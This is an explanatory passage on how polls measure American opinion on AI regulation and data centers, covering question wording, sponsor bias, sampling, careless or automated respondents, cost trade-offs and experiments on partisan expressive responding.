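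Even the number of people who say they have heard about data center construction depends on how the pollster asks. Blue Rose asked how much people had heard about the construction of new data centers in the United States, and 11% said "a lot". The Rainey Center, a think tank, first told people that large technology companies were building data centers in many communities and then asked whether they were aware of it, which makes it harder to deny being aware. According to the Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026), 37% said they were "very aware" in February and 45% did in May.

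### Polls by interested parties

The Rainey Center's report is partly a guide to the arguments companies and politicians should use to win support for data centers. In May 2026, the center told 1,010 registered voters that modern data centers recycle water much as car washes do, and that many use the same water for up to ten years. It then asked whether "knowing this information" changed their view. Thirty-seven percent said it made them more supportive and 6% less supportive. The center concluded that opposition rests on misinformation "that crumbles when voters get the facts".

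The result can't support that conclusion. Voters heard one side's claim presented as fact and were not told that some data centers do use a lot of water. They also had to estimate how much their opinion had changed, which people do poorly. Someone who moved from strong to mild opposition would count as "more supportive", as would a supporter who merely liked the news. More than half reported no change or were not sure. A fair test would show the statement to a random half of voters and then ask everyone the same question about whether they support data centers.

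The center's most effective argument told voters that "a lot of lies" had been spread about data centers and then gave them "the truth". The share of voters who said it made them more likely to support construction was 37 points higher than the share who said it made them less likely. That result may be useful for public relations, but it is very weak evidence of what voters thought before they took the survey.

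Blue Rose Research produced its data center research for America Is All In, a coalition that campaigns for action on climate change, and its report includes messages for candidates for governor, some of them explicitly Democratic. Its question about local taxes shows how sponsors with different interests can get opposite pictures of the same public. The Rainey Center told voters that data centers pay large amounts in tax and so lower their neighbors' property taxes. Voters who said this made them more likely to support construction outnumbered those who said it made them less likely by 36 points. Blue Rose asked people which of two claims about taxes was closer to their view. 16% thought data centers lowered residents' tax bills, 49% thought they often received tax breaks without giving enough back, and 35% were not sure. Both results could be accurate, since many voters would like data centers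 more if the centers cut local taxes, but few believe they do.

Blue Rose reports that 64% "picked" higher utility costs as a concern about data centers and that 51% picked air pollution from fossil fuels. But respondents saw two randomly chosen concerns at a time and had to say which was worse. One concern in each pair had to be picked, so the average concern was picked half the time, no matter how worried people were. The 51% therefore means that air pollution was a middling concern compared with the others, not that half of Americans worry about it.

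The sharpest criticism of Blue Rose comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose funders include large technology companies. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* calls another Blue Rose report on AI "a Democratic Party messaging document". ITIF's best example is a question in which respondents had to choose between helping American workers, even if this limited technology companies' profits, and giving those companies incentives, even if they profited "while eliminating jobs". Respondents who thought incentives would create jobs had no way to say so.

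ITIF also objects that Blue Rose gave prominence to the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, and little to the near-even split between optimists and pessimists about AI's future. The question behind the 69% figure was fair, since it offered "mostly beneficial" alongside "mostly harmful". But it began "If AI became more intelligent than humans", and the summary in Blue Rose's data center research omits that condition. The summary misleadingly reports the figure as the share of people who believe that AI's rise will be mostly harmful for society.

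ITIF also objects to a political advertisement that Blue Rose tested, which told voters that AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF says no credible research supports that number. Like the Rainey Center's tests, this one measures how well a claim sways voters, and it would mislead only someone who mistook their reactions for opinions they already held.

ITIF concedes that "economic insecurity is real" and does not claim that Blue Rose invented the public's unease. A concession like this deserves more weight than a finding that suits its sponsor. Similarly, the Rainey Center's most credible finding may be that 48% of voters viewed data centers unfavorably and 29% favorably, because it had the least reason to want that result.

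Sponsors can also try to write neutral questions. Toscano and Stone work for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal efforts to stop states from regulating AI. They cite respondents' complaints that the survey favored AI as evidence that it was not biased against AI. This is weak evidence, since people who write comments often have strong views and may see bias in a neutral question. Their main finding, that 71% view AI's future negatively, comes from asking whether AI was "a big threat", "concerning", "intriguing" or "exciting", though many people presumably find it both concerning and intriguing.

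### Who answers online surveys

A carefully worded survey is still unreliable if it reaches the wrong people. Pollsters recruit respondents in two main ways. For a probability sample, they draw people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone. Pew, for example, sends letters to a random selection from a list of all US home addresses. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up themselves, usually for a reward. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, and AIPI, Blue Rose and the Rainey Center surveyed people through online panels.

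Opt-in samples can differ greatly. In late 2024, researchers gave the same survey on AI to 1,099 Americans recruited by Ipsos and other panel companies, and to 1,510 recruited by Prolific, a platform popular with academics. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* reports that answers differed significantly on 82% of the questions. In the first sample, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 57% in the Prolific sample. Prolific's respondents also saw less risk in AI.

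Pollsters usually correct such differences by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population in traits such as age and education. Weighting would not have helped much here, because experience with AI, politics, income, age and sex together explained little or none of the gap. The samples did differ greatly in experience, as 64% of Prolific's respondents had held a conversation with an AI or robot, compared with 29% of Ipsos's. The researchers consider the Ipsos sample more representative because it matched the census better. But its members also came from online panels, so the true figure for the ban could be closer to 57%.

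Polls that use different sampling methods can still agree. Blue Rose, which uses online panels, and AP-NORC, which uses a probability sample, got almost the same result on the pace of AI when people who gave no answer were excluded. Courtney Kennedy, who heads survey methods at Pew Research Center, says in its *Q&A* that opt-in polls can match probability polls at measuring what all adults think about a topic. She also warns that probability polls go wrong when pollsters weight them badly.

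### Careless and automated respondents

Opt-in polls are least reliable on rare answers. Some people rush through surveys for the reward without reading the questions. Suppose 2% of the public would truthfully answer "yes" to a question, and 5% of respondents click "yes" or "no" at random. The attentive 95% contribute 1.9 percentage points of "yes" answers, and half of the careless 5% contribute another 2.5. The result is 4.4%, more than double the true figure, and most of those "yes" answers come from people who were not paying attention. Kennedy notes that careless respondents tend to give positive answers such as "yes" or "approve", which makes the problem worse.

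| True share answering "yes" | Result if 5% answer at random | Result if 5% always answer "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.4% | 6.9% |
| 20% | 21.5% | 24.0% |
| 65% | 64.3% | 66.8% |

Careless respondents are therefore unlikely to explain the large majorities for regulating AI, but they can explain much of a small percentage. In Toscano and Stone's survey, 2% of voters said they had already lost a job to AI. If 5% of respondents had picked at random among the five possible answers, they would have made up about half of that 2%.

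Careless answers can also create false correlations. In POLITICO's poll, 53% of people living within a mile of a data center supported building a new one, compared with 31% of those at least 20 miles away. Plautz and Marshall suggest that people in cities have grown used to data centers. That may be right, but few Americans live that close to one, and a respondent who always clicks the first or most positive answer could report both living near a data center and supporting a new one.

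Automated respondents are a newer danger. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth, built a program that completed online surveys while posing as an ordinary person. The program passed 99.8% of the checks meant to catch inattentive or automated respondents, according to *How AI can rig polls* (2025), a Dartmouth press release. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake answers would have been enough to reverse the predicted winner in seven major national polls before the 2024 election.

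So few fake answers were needed because the election polls were almost tied. In a poll of 1,000 people where 65% want more regulation of AI, it would take 300 fake answers against regulation to bring the figure down to 50%. Westwood showed what such a program can do, but he did not show how many are already answering surveys. His warning that "we can no longer trust that survey responses are coming from real people" applies most clearly to surveys that anyone can join.

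Kennedy argues that Pew's panel does not face the same threat, because nobody can sign up for it. She imagines a fraudster with five automated accounts on opt-in sites, who could earn $30,000 a month from surveys paying a dollar each. A Pew panelist has one account, takes fewer than two surveys a month and receives about $11 for each, so the same person could make about $22 a month. Pew has a stake in defending its more expensive method, but the argument seems sound. It also applies to someone who wants to change the results rather than earn money, such as a foreign government, because Pew would first have to invite them by letter.

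Kennedy also says that opt-in polls have produced wrong figures for young adults. Blue Rose found that people aged 18 to 34 were more often optimistic than pessimistic about AI's future, by 11 points, while those over 65 leaned slightly toward pessimism. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, people under 30 were more often negative than positive about AI, by 14 points, almost exactly the same margin as people over 65. The polls asked different questions, so each could be right about what it measured. But surveys that choose their respondents at random are a better guide than either poll to whether the young are more favorable to AI than the old.

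## Answers when costs, trade-offs and arguments are stated

Even a neutral question put to a good sample usually leaves out a policy's costs. The senator's testing bill would have costs, and its opponents would tell voters about them. Some pollsters have therefore stated a cost, set one goal against another, or presented arguments on both sides before asking for an opinion. In these surveys, support for safety rules mostly held up. But support for a local data center fell by half when the question included a modest increase in energy bills, and the lead for slowing AI down mostly disappeared when the question mentioned the possibility of falling behind other countries.

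### A price on local data centers

In a January 2026 poll, POLITICO found more support than opposition for a new data center within three miles of people's homes. It also asked about projects that would raise monthly energy bills. The results that Plautz and Marshall report don't all describe the same group of people.

| Increase in monthly bill | Result | Group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% support, 28% oppose | All respondents |
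| $10 | Support halved | Not specified |
| $25 | 39% support, 48% oppose | Initial supporters |
| $50 | Almost 60% oppose | Not specified, but probably initial supporters |

The 39% at $25 is a share of initial supporters, so it is not a slight rise from the 37% in the first row. About six in ten initial supporters no longer supported the project at that price. If those supporters were the 37% in the first row, about 14% of all adults would still be in favor. At least 46% would be opposed, assuming the original opponents had not changed their minds.

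Most of the drop in support came at the lowest price. Of every 100 initial supporters, about 50 dropped out at $10 and about 11 more at $25. Plautz and Marshall mention a 2023 University of Chicago poll with a similar pattern, in which most people would pay $1 a month to combat climate change, 43% would pay $10 and 36% would pay $40. Many people may react more to the existence of a cost than to its size. But some may expect little benefit from a data center and reasonably refuse to pay anything for it. And $10 is not trivial to everyone. In Cygnal's *The New Politics of Power* (2026), 53% of 1,500 likely voters said that a grid fee of $5 to $10 would be a strain.

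Christopher Borick, a political scientist at Muhlenberg College, told Plautz and Marshall that such a quick decline shows how fragile the support is, and that opponents may feel more strongly than supporters. The published results can't confirm that opponents feel more strongly, because they include no matching offer to opponents, such as $10 off their bills.

Naming a price may have changed what people expected to pay, or only reminded them of a cost they already expected. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that 66% of 1,000 Americans surveyed in November 2025 already expected a nearby data center to raise electricity prices. Many of the initial supporters in POLITICO's poll presumably expected this too. Some may have withdrawn their support because the question brought the cost to mind, as Zaller's model would predict,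 and others because they had expected to pay less than $10.

The increase was also hypothetical. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimates that data centers modestly lowered average US retail electricity rates between 2015 and 2024. Plautz and Marshall cite a report that found data centers had not yet raised prices nationally but linked them to higher prices on the grid serving parts of the Midwest and Mid-Atlantic.

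Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the November survey, found that people who expected lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support a data center than people who expected higher ones. That link was about half as strong once he accounted for expected effects on pollution, jobs, growth and the community's quality of life. Quality of life was linked to support nearly three times as strongly as anything else he measured. That result is of limited use because asking whether a data center would make a community a better place to live is close to asking whether people want one there.

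Ansolabehere concluded that Americans judge data centers as they judge other big industrial projects, by weighing benefits against burdens. The National Security Institute's experiment later in 2026 suggested otherwise, though opinion may have changed in between. *The tech industry's political maze on AI data centers* (Bordelon and Miller, 2026) described national opinion as still unsettled in February. By July, POLITICO's pollster found that 53% of Kamala Harris voters and 33% of Trump voters opposed a data center within three miles, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*.

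Stating conditions in a question can raise support, much as stating a price lowers it. Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* found that supporters outnumbered opponents by 25 points when the question specified clean energy. In its July *National Tracking Poll* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) gave 2,202 registered voters three positions to choose from. The largest group, 42%, said data centers provide benefits but should disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules. Another 29% said the costs outweighed the benefits and communities should limit construction, 14% said communities should support it, and 15% were not sure. At about the same time, Annenberg found 61% opposed to a local data center. Both results can be accurate, because people could choose ARI's middle position without wanting a data center near their home.

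### Slowing down or falling behind

In September 2026, POLITICO's pollster surveyed 2,064 adults online about the dangers of advanced AI. Sixty-three percent saw what POLITICO called a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. That figure combines the 17% who called it "almost certain", the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 26% who saw a moderate one, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

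When respondents had to choose, 48% said AI was already good enough and developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% said developers should continue because advanced AI could bring large benefits. At least 15% of adults therefore saw a moderate or greater risk to humanity but did not choose a pause.

Respondents were more evenly split when asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries, as Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead.

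Someone who fears AI may still oppose an American slowdown because they doubt it would help if China carried on, since the dangerous system would then come from somewhere else. Opposition from half the country therefore doesn't show that half the country cares more about winning the AI race than about safety. Asking about a slowdown that every leading country had joined would show how much of the opposition comes from this doubt.

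When people rated goals separately, they put safety well ahead, but these ratings did not predict the split. In the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. People can rate several goals as very important without deciding which they would give up, and most Americans in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* also considered American leadership in AI important.

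Safety standards are more popular than a slowdown, perhaps partly because a country can adopt them without losing its lead in AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released two weeks after POLITICO's results, found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies.

### Choosing between policy packages

Researchers can measure trade-offs more systematically with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policy packages whose features vary at random. For example, a respondent might choose between national rules written by a government to protect people's safety and international rules written by technology firms to promote innovation. Researchers cannot tell from this one choice which feature mattered to her. But because the features vary at random, safety proposals and innovation proposals have the same mix of other features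 over thousands of choices. If people choose the safety proposals more often, the safety goal must be the reason.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each of three areas (the workplace, policing and warfare), each person read about the benefits and risks of AI and then compared three pairs of proposals. The proposals had three features with two options each.

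| Feature | More popular option | Less popular option | Difference in chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | People's safety | Innovation | 12.5 points |
| Who develops the rules | Government | Technology firms | 2.9 points |
| Level | International | National | 2.9 points |

When a safety proposal was paired with an innovation proposal, people chose safety about 61% of the time and innovation about 39%. That gap is wider than 12.5 points because the 12.5 points also include the roughly 43% of pairs in which both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. Overall, people chose 56% of safety proposals and 44% of innovation proposals. If *p* is the share who chose safety when the purposes differed, then 0.43 × 0.50 + 0.57 × *p* = 0.56, which makes *p* about 0.61.

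Many respondents also chose casually. They picked the first of the two proposals 56% of the time, so being listed first helped a proposal almost as much as being about safety. The order doesn't bias the results, because each proposal was equally likely to appear first. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, and those who passed had slightly stronger preferences.

The preference for safety appeared in the first set of proposals people saw and changed little afterward. The preference for governments over firms was three to four points stronger in the second and third sets than in the first, which implies that respondents across the seven countries started with almost no preference between the two. They may have needed practice to work out what they thought, or the earlier questions may have influenced their later answers.

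Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety. They also favored government over technology firms, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. In China the preference for safety was too small to distinguish from chance, so the American result may not hold in countries where people are more hopeful about AI.

Every proposal in the experiment was a form of regulation, so the choices can't show whether people preferred regulation to no regulation. When respondents rated the proposals separately on a seven-point scale, even the less popular ones scored above the midpoint on average. The proposals also didn't mention any costs, which makes a goal like "strengthening people's safety against AI harms" easy to endorse.

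### Arguments on both sides

The closest test of the senator's bill is a summer 2025 survey of 1,202 adults from opt-in panels by the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland. One proposal would require AI programs to pass tests before anyone used them for important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job. Respondents read background on AI's benefits and dangers, then five arguments for the proposal and five against. The opposing arguments included claims that testing would hurt innovation, that companies would pass the costs on to consumers, and that federal officials would build their own biases into the tests.

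In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, 79% of respondents favored the proposal after reading all this and 20% opposed it. Support was 84% among Republicans, 81% among Democrats and 63% among independents. Support ranged from 74% to 80% for government audits of AI programs already in use, disclosure of training data, labels on deepfakes, a ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements, and a treaty against weapons that fire without a human decision.

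Respondents favored the policies even though 53% to 69% found each opposing argument convincing. For the first pair of arguments about testing, 83% found the one in favor convincing and 60% the one against, so at least 43% found both convincing. Agreement bias may explain some of this overlap, but the overlap also fits Zaller's view that most people have considerations on both sides of an issue.

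The survey can't show how many people changed their minds because of the arguments, since nobody gave an opinion before reading them. The audit proposal came with no arguments of its own, yet 78% supported it, almost the same share as for testing. This may mean the arguments made little difference, or people may have applied what they had just read about testing to audits.

Some of the 79% who favored the testing proposal were lukewarm. Only 70% of adults rated it as better than "just tolerable", so at least 9% favored it while considering it tolerable at best. Almost everyone gave an opinion, although 31% had heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI. Some of them probably had no opinion before the survey, and the background and arguments may have given them one.

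### How far one-sided information moves answers

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) measured how much a single one-sided text can change answers. The researchers recruited 2,142 Americans through Prolific and randomly assigned them to read good news about AI and the environment, bad news, or nothing. The good news was that AI could help cut energy use and carbon emissions in buildings. The bad news was that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Random assignment avoids the weakness of the Rainey Center's tests, which asked people to estimate how far their own views had changed.

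On a scale from −100 to +100, people who read nothing rated AI's environmental impact at about +9 on average. Reading good news raised that average by 21 points and reading bad news lowered it by 29, which left the two groups 50 points apart, a quarter of the scale. Whether the text cited a scientist or a news article made little difference.

Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less. It averaged +42 among people who read nothing. The bad news raised it by 5 points, and the good news lowered it by 4, which was within the range of chance. People who had just read that AI could help the environment still favored more regulation, by about 37 points on average, so their support evidently depended on more than their view of AI's energy use. Support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling changed more, rising 15 points after the good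 news, which was directly about energy use in buildings.

The bad news also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 11 points. But in Annenberg's panel, general views of AI did not worsen during months of bad news about data centers. People can evidently connect AI's energy use with its wider effects right after reading about it, but they may not do so months later in an ordinary survey. Brodeur and colleagues did not test whether any of the effects they found lasted.

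People may change their answers because their opinions are weak or because they are responding reasonably to new facts. A man who would accept a data center at no cost but refuses one that adds $120 a year to his bills may have a firm view of what it is worth to him. A man who has never thought about data centers and objects at the first mention of a drawback would give the same two answers. To tell them apart, a pollster could offer a matching benefit and ask again a few weeks later. The first man's answers should follow the price each time, while the second man's would depend more on what he had heard last.

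A steady answer doesn't prove that an opinion is considered, since people can repeat a general preference for safety without taking in the arguments against it. The questions also tested the policies unequally. Supporters of data centers had to accept a specific increase in their bills, while supporters of AI testing only had to read that companies might pass on their costs. A comparable question would be whether people still wanted the senator's bill if it added $10 a month to the price of the AI services they use, or delayed a useful medical program by a year.

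## Experiments that pay people for accurate answers

In these experiments, researchers ask factual questions, offer a randomly chosen group of respondents a payment for each correct answer, and test whether the payment makes Democrats and Republicans answer more alike. The earliest results suggested that small payments would eliminate more than half of the parties' disagreement about facts. Later studies have found a reduction closer to a quarter or a third, and researchers still disagree about what explains it.

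*You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2013) gives a typical example of the disagreement. In 1988, at the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency, a national survey asked whether unemployment had improved since 1980. Unemployment had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5%. More than 80% of strong Republicans said it had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. Some of the other strong Democrats may have believed that unemployment had risen. Others may have known that it had fallen but refused to give Reagan the credit, or may not have known and assumed that things must have gone badly under a president they disliked.

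### When cheering beats honesty

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, built a model of how people choose between such answers. A respondent can get three things out of an answer: the satisfaction of being honest, money, and the pleasure of supporting her party. The value of an answer to her is

(1 + I) × p + c × e

where *p* is the chance she gives the answer of being right, *I* is the payment for a correct answer and *c* is her taste for cheering. The last term, *e*, is 1 if the answer flatters her party and 0 if it doesn't. The 1 in the brackets stands for the value of honesty, so a payment of I = 1 matters as much to her as telling the truth.

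Suppose a Democrat is asked whether unemployment rose or fell under a Republican president. Answering "rose" makes her party look better, but she thinks that answer has only a 0.3 chance of being right. The value she places on giving the answer that favors her party is 0.5.

| Payment | Value of "rose" | Value of "fell" | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.7 | Rose |
| I = 1 | 2 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.1 | 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 | Fell |

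With two possible answers, she gives the flattering one whenever *c* is at least (1 + I) × (1 − 2p). Her *c* is 0.5, so without payment, when the threshold is 0.4, she gives the flattering answer. A payment of I = 1 raises the threshold to 0.8, and she answers sincerely. Any payment above 0.25 would change her answer.

Payment works less well on people who are unsure. If she gave "rose" a 0.45 chance, the payment would have to exceed 4. At 0.5 no payment would work, because both answers are equally likely to earn the money and only one lets her cheer. A gap between Democrats and Republicans that remains when people are paid may therefore come from people who don't know the answer or who value cheering more than the money on offer, so it doesn't prove that the two groups believe different things.

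For this reason Bullock and colleagues also tried paying people to say "don't know". In the model, that answer has a fixed value, set at 1.25 in an illustration (0.5 for honesty and 0.75 in payment). If a correct answer pays I = 1, someone who is completely unsure and has a mild taste for cheering (c = 0.2) values the flattering answer at 1.2 and the other at 1.0, so she says she doesn't know. Someone equally unsure with c = 0.5 would still give the flattering answer.

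### The first experiments

Bullock and colleagues ran their first test in October 2008, in an online survey whose sample was designed to resemble the US adult population. They analyzed the answers of 419 Democrats and Republicans to ten questions on subjects such as casualties in Iraq and the economy under George W. Bush. Everyone had 20 seconds per question. About half of them earned an entry in a drawing for a $200 gift certificate with each correct answer, a reward the researchers valued at roughly 17 cents per answer.

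They scored each answer from 0 (most Republican) to 1 (most Democratic) and compared the parties' averages on the eight questions that clearly divided the unpaid group. The partisan gap was 11.8% of the scale without the prize and 5.3% with it, a fall of 55%. Choosing the questions this way may have exaggerated the fall a little, because some gaps in the unpaid group were probably large partly by chance and would have been smaller in any other group.

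The second experiment, in 2012, had 795 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for money. They answered by moving a slider that covered a fifth of the scale, and an answer was correct if the slider overlapped the true figure. One group received a flat bonus. A second earned between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer. The third earned the same for correct answers and was also paid for answering "don't know", at between a fifth and a third of the amount for a correct answer.

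The gap between the parties' answers was 14.5% of the scale in the unpaid group, 5.8% in the group paid for correct answers, and 2.8% in the group also paid for answering "don't know". Compared with no payment, these are reductions of 60% and about 80%. On the question about the change in unemployment under Bush, gaps of these sizes correspond to differences of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points.

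In the third group, 48% of answers were "don't know". A blind guess with the slider would earn, on average, about a fifth as much as a correct answer. Even when "don't know" paid only that much, 46% chose it. In the published version, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) concluded that Americans know little about politics but often recognize that they don't know.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of insincerity than it seems. The researchers scored every "don't know" at the same point for both parties, so those answers could not contribute to the gap. If they had rescored a random 48% of the second group's answers the same way, its gap would have shrunk from 5.8% to about 3.0%, almost exactly the third group's gap. The people who chose "don't know" were therefore probably about as partisan as everyone else.

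Malka and Adelman (2022) raise a related objection in *Expressive Survey Responding*. A Democrat who doesn't know how unemployment changed might sincerely guess from her general view of Bush's record. If the survey pays for "don't know" answers, she chooses that instead. This shrinks the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers, even though her guess was never just a way to show support for her party.

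Even earlier, Prior and colleagues surveyed probability samples of 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Respondents estimated economic figures such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, and some could earn $1 (in 2004) or $2 (in 2008) for each correct answer. In 2008, another group received no money but read that it was "really important" to answer as accurately as possible. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to overstate the country's economic problems. Offering money and making the appeal each cut that difference by about half.

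This result applies to people with clear partisan motives. For 2008, the researchers excluded the 40% of Republicans who disapproved of Bush's handling of the economy, because those Republicans might have wanted both to defend their party and to criticize its president.

The effect was also much smaller when a question named Bush, as a random half of the 2008 questions did. The incentives (money or the appeal) cut the gap in overstating problems from 16 points to 5 when the question didn't name him, but only from 22 to 16 when it did. Malka and Adelman report that in the published version, which measured bias differently, neither incentive reduced it when the question mentioned Bush. Naming a politician evidently makes answers more partisan and makes money less effective at reducing that partisanship.

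### Photographs, voting records and lists

Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks found a way to detect misreporting without paying anyone. In January 2017, President Trump claimed that his inauguration had drawn a larger crowd than Barack Obama's in 2009. The researchers showed people a photograph of each crowd and asked which had more people. The answer was obvious from the pictures, yet about 15% of Republicans chose the smaller crowd, compared with 4% of Democrats.

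Malka and Adelman report that 15% of Trump voters chose the smaller crowd, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters and 3% of people who had not voted. If the 3% represents ordinary mistakes, about 12% of Trump voters knowingly gave a false answer. That is strong evidence that misreporting happens, but about 85% of Trump voters contradicted the president. The method also works only for claims so implausible that hardly anyone could believe them, and few political disputes involve such claims.

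Researchers can also check survey answers against voting records. After Republican politicians attacked mail-in voting in 2020, a team led by Enrijeta Shino asked registered voters in Florida how they usually voted and compared their answers with official records. A sizeable share of the Republicans who usually voted by mail said they usually voted in person. Some may have misremembered, but that is unlikely for people who had voted by mail in several elections in a row.

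A list experiment lets people admit to a view without revealing which individuals hold it. Half the respondents see four statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.2, the difference implies that about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement. The method should reduce the pressure to look loyal in front of an interviewer, but people may still choose an answer because they enjoy supporting their side.

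Researchers have also tried giving people a separate chance to express their feelings, because people may otherwise express them by answering a different question inaccurately. For example, a diner who hated the food may call the service terrible if the restaurant asks only about the service. Omer Yair and Gregory Huber tested this idea with ratings of people's attractiveness. Democrats rated people from the other party as less attractive, but this bias fell by half if they could express their political views first or knew they could do so afterward. Republicans showed no such bias to begin with.

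The simplest method is to ask people to be honest or accurate, and results have been mixed. Such an appeal worked for Prior and colleagues, but a similar one that Bullock and colleagues tried in 2008 did not significantly reduce the gap.

### What 44 studies show together

*Partisan Expressive Responding* (2026), by Matthew Graham, a political scientist at Temple University, reanalyzes the original data from 44 American studies of these methods, treating all of it in the same way. The studies appeared in 25 articles and include about 250,000 answers from 71,000 people. Graham scored each answer on a scale from most Democratic to most Republican and compared the partisan gap with and without each of 52 treatments, such as a payment or a request for honesty.

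On average, the gap shrank by about a quarter, from about 19% of the scale to about 14% (a reduction of 4.7 points, with a standard error of 0.7). It narrowed in 39 of the 48 comparisons that included both parties, and 20 of those comparisons were statistically significant. Judging by the spread Graham estimated, it would be unsurprising for one study to find a reduction of ten points and another to find none.

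The one-quarter figure averages strong and weak methods together. The 23 payment treatments removed about a third of the gap. Asking people to be honest, or letting them express a feeling first, removed only about two points of the scale, and list experiments found no sign of expressive responding. These weaker methods lower the average, but they don't explain why payment itself went from removing 55% or 60% of the gap to removing a third. Most of that decline comes from the size of the initial gaps.

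| Payment for correct answers | Gap without payment | Gap with payment | Points removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullock and colleagues, 2008 | 11.8% of scale | 5.3% | 6.5 | 55% |
| Bullock and colleagues, 2012 | 14.5% | 5.8% | 8.7 | 60% |
| Average of Graham's 23 treatments | About 18% | About 12% | About 6 | About one third |

On average, payment narrowed the gap between the parties by roughly as many scale points as in the 2008 experiment. But many later studies asked questions on which the parties were further apart, so a six-point reduction left most of the gap in place. The high percentage reductions in early studies came from questions on which Democrats and Republicans had not disagreed very much.

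Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, asked about highly disputed claims, including whether scientists agree that humans are warming the planet and whether millions of people voted illegally in 2016. According to Malka and Adelman, most of the gaps between the parties were between 30 and 50 percentage points, and paying for correct answers reduced them by about a third on average, which still left the parties far apart.

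The same two researchers found that payments had even less effect on answers about COVID-19. For *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*, they asked five questions in July 2020 about the origins, risks and consequences of the virus. Partisan gaps ranged from zero to 50 points, and paying 25 cents or $1 per correct answer did not reduce them. On other political questions in the same survey, payments reduced the average gap of 32 points by only 6 to 9 points. Peterson told PsyPost that the gaps might shrink more on topics where being wrong has worse consequences.

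Hunt Allcott and colleagues found a similar result in April 2020. When they asked people to predict the number of confirmed COVID-19 cases in the United States, Democrats expected more cases than Republicans did, whether or not they were paid for accuracy. Mobile phone location data was consistent with this difference, as people in Republican-voting counties were keeping less distance from one another. But payment greatly narrowed the gap when the researchers asked people to predict how many would approve of Trump's handling of the virus, a question that gives people an easy way to praise or criticize him.

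Across Graham's studies, expressive responding was most evident on economic conditions, guns, immigration, recent headlines and the president's popularity, and least evident on COVID-19. He cautions against relying heavily on this ranking, because 29 of the 44 studies covered a single topic and usually used a single method. If paying people reduces expressive responding more than asking them to be honest does, for example, a topic studied with payments will seem to involve more of it.

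Evidence from outside these experiments suggests that the subject of a question does affect how partisan the answers are. *Economic Evaluations and Partisan Faultfinding* (2025) compared questions about the economy in Gallup's daily surveys and found that answers about society as a whole were the most prone to partisanship, while answers about people's own finances were less so.

When the average Democrat's answer to a question was near one end of the scale, the average Republican's was usually near the same end, even though researchers had chosen the questions because they expected partisan bias. Across questions, the correlation between the two averages was 0.81 without any treatment and 0.86 with one.

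### Other reasons money changes answers

Payment could narrow a partisan gap even if no one had been giving answers they didn't believe to support their party, most obviously by prompting people to look up the answers. Bullock and colleagues tested for this by including two obscure questions, on the price of gold and the date of Bangladesh's independence. People with a chance at the prize got these right no more often than anyone else. Prior and colleagues limited the time for each question and found that payment had the same effect on people with slow internet connections, who could hardly have searched in time, as on people with fast ones.

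Graham thinks such precautions work only partly, but cheating would have to be widespread to explain the whole effect. If 10% of each party looked up the right answer, and those people were otherwise typical of their party, the gap between the parties would shrink by 10%. Cheating alone could produce the 55% fall in the first experiment only if more than half of the respondents found the answers within 20 seconds.

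People may also give the answer they expect the researcher to reward. In October 2012, Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, suggested that the Obama administration had manipulated the official unemployment rate, which was 7.8%. Someone who agreed with Welch could still answer 7.8% to collect a dollar. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking for the official rate instead of "the unemployment rate", but the question then no longer measures whether people trust the official figure. The problem is harder to avoid with conspiracy theories, where believers and researchers disagree about which sources to trust.

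A smaller partisan gap doesn't necessarily mean more accurate answers, either. Malka and Adelman note that payments narrowed the gap in Bullock and colleagues' experiments without making answers more accurate. For example, if the true figure makes Democrats look good, a Democrat who stops leaning toward her party will move away from the truth.

### Misreporting or biased reasoning

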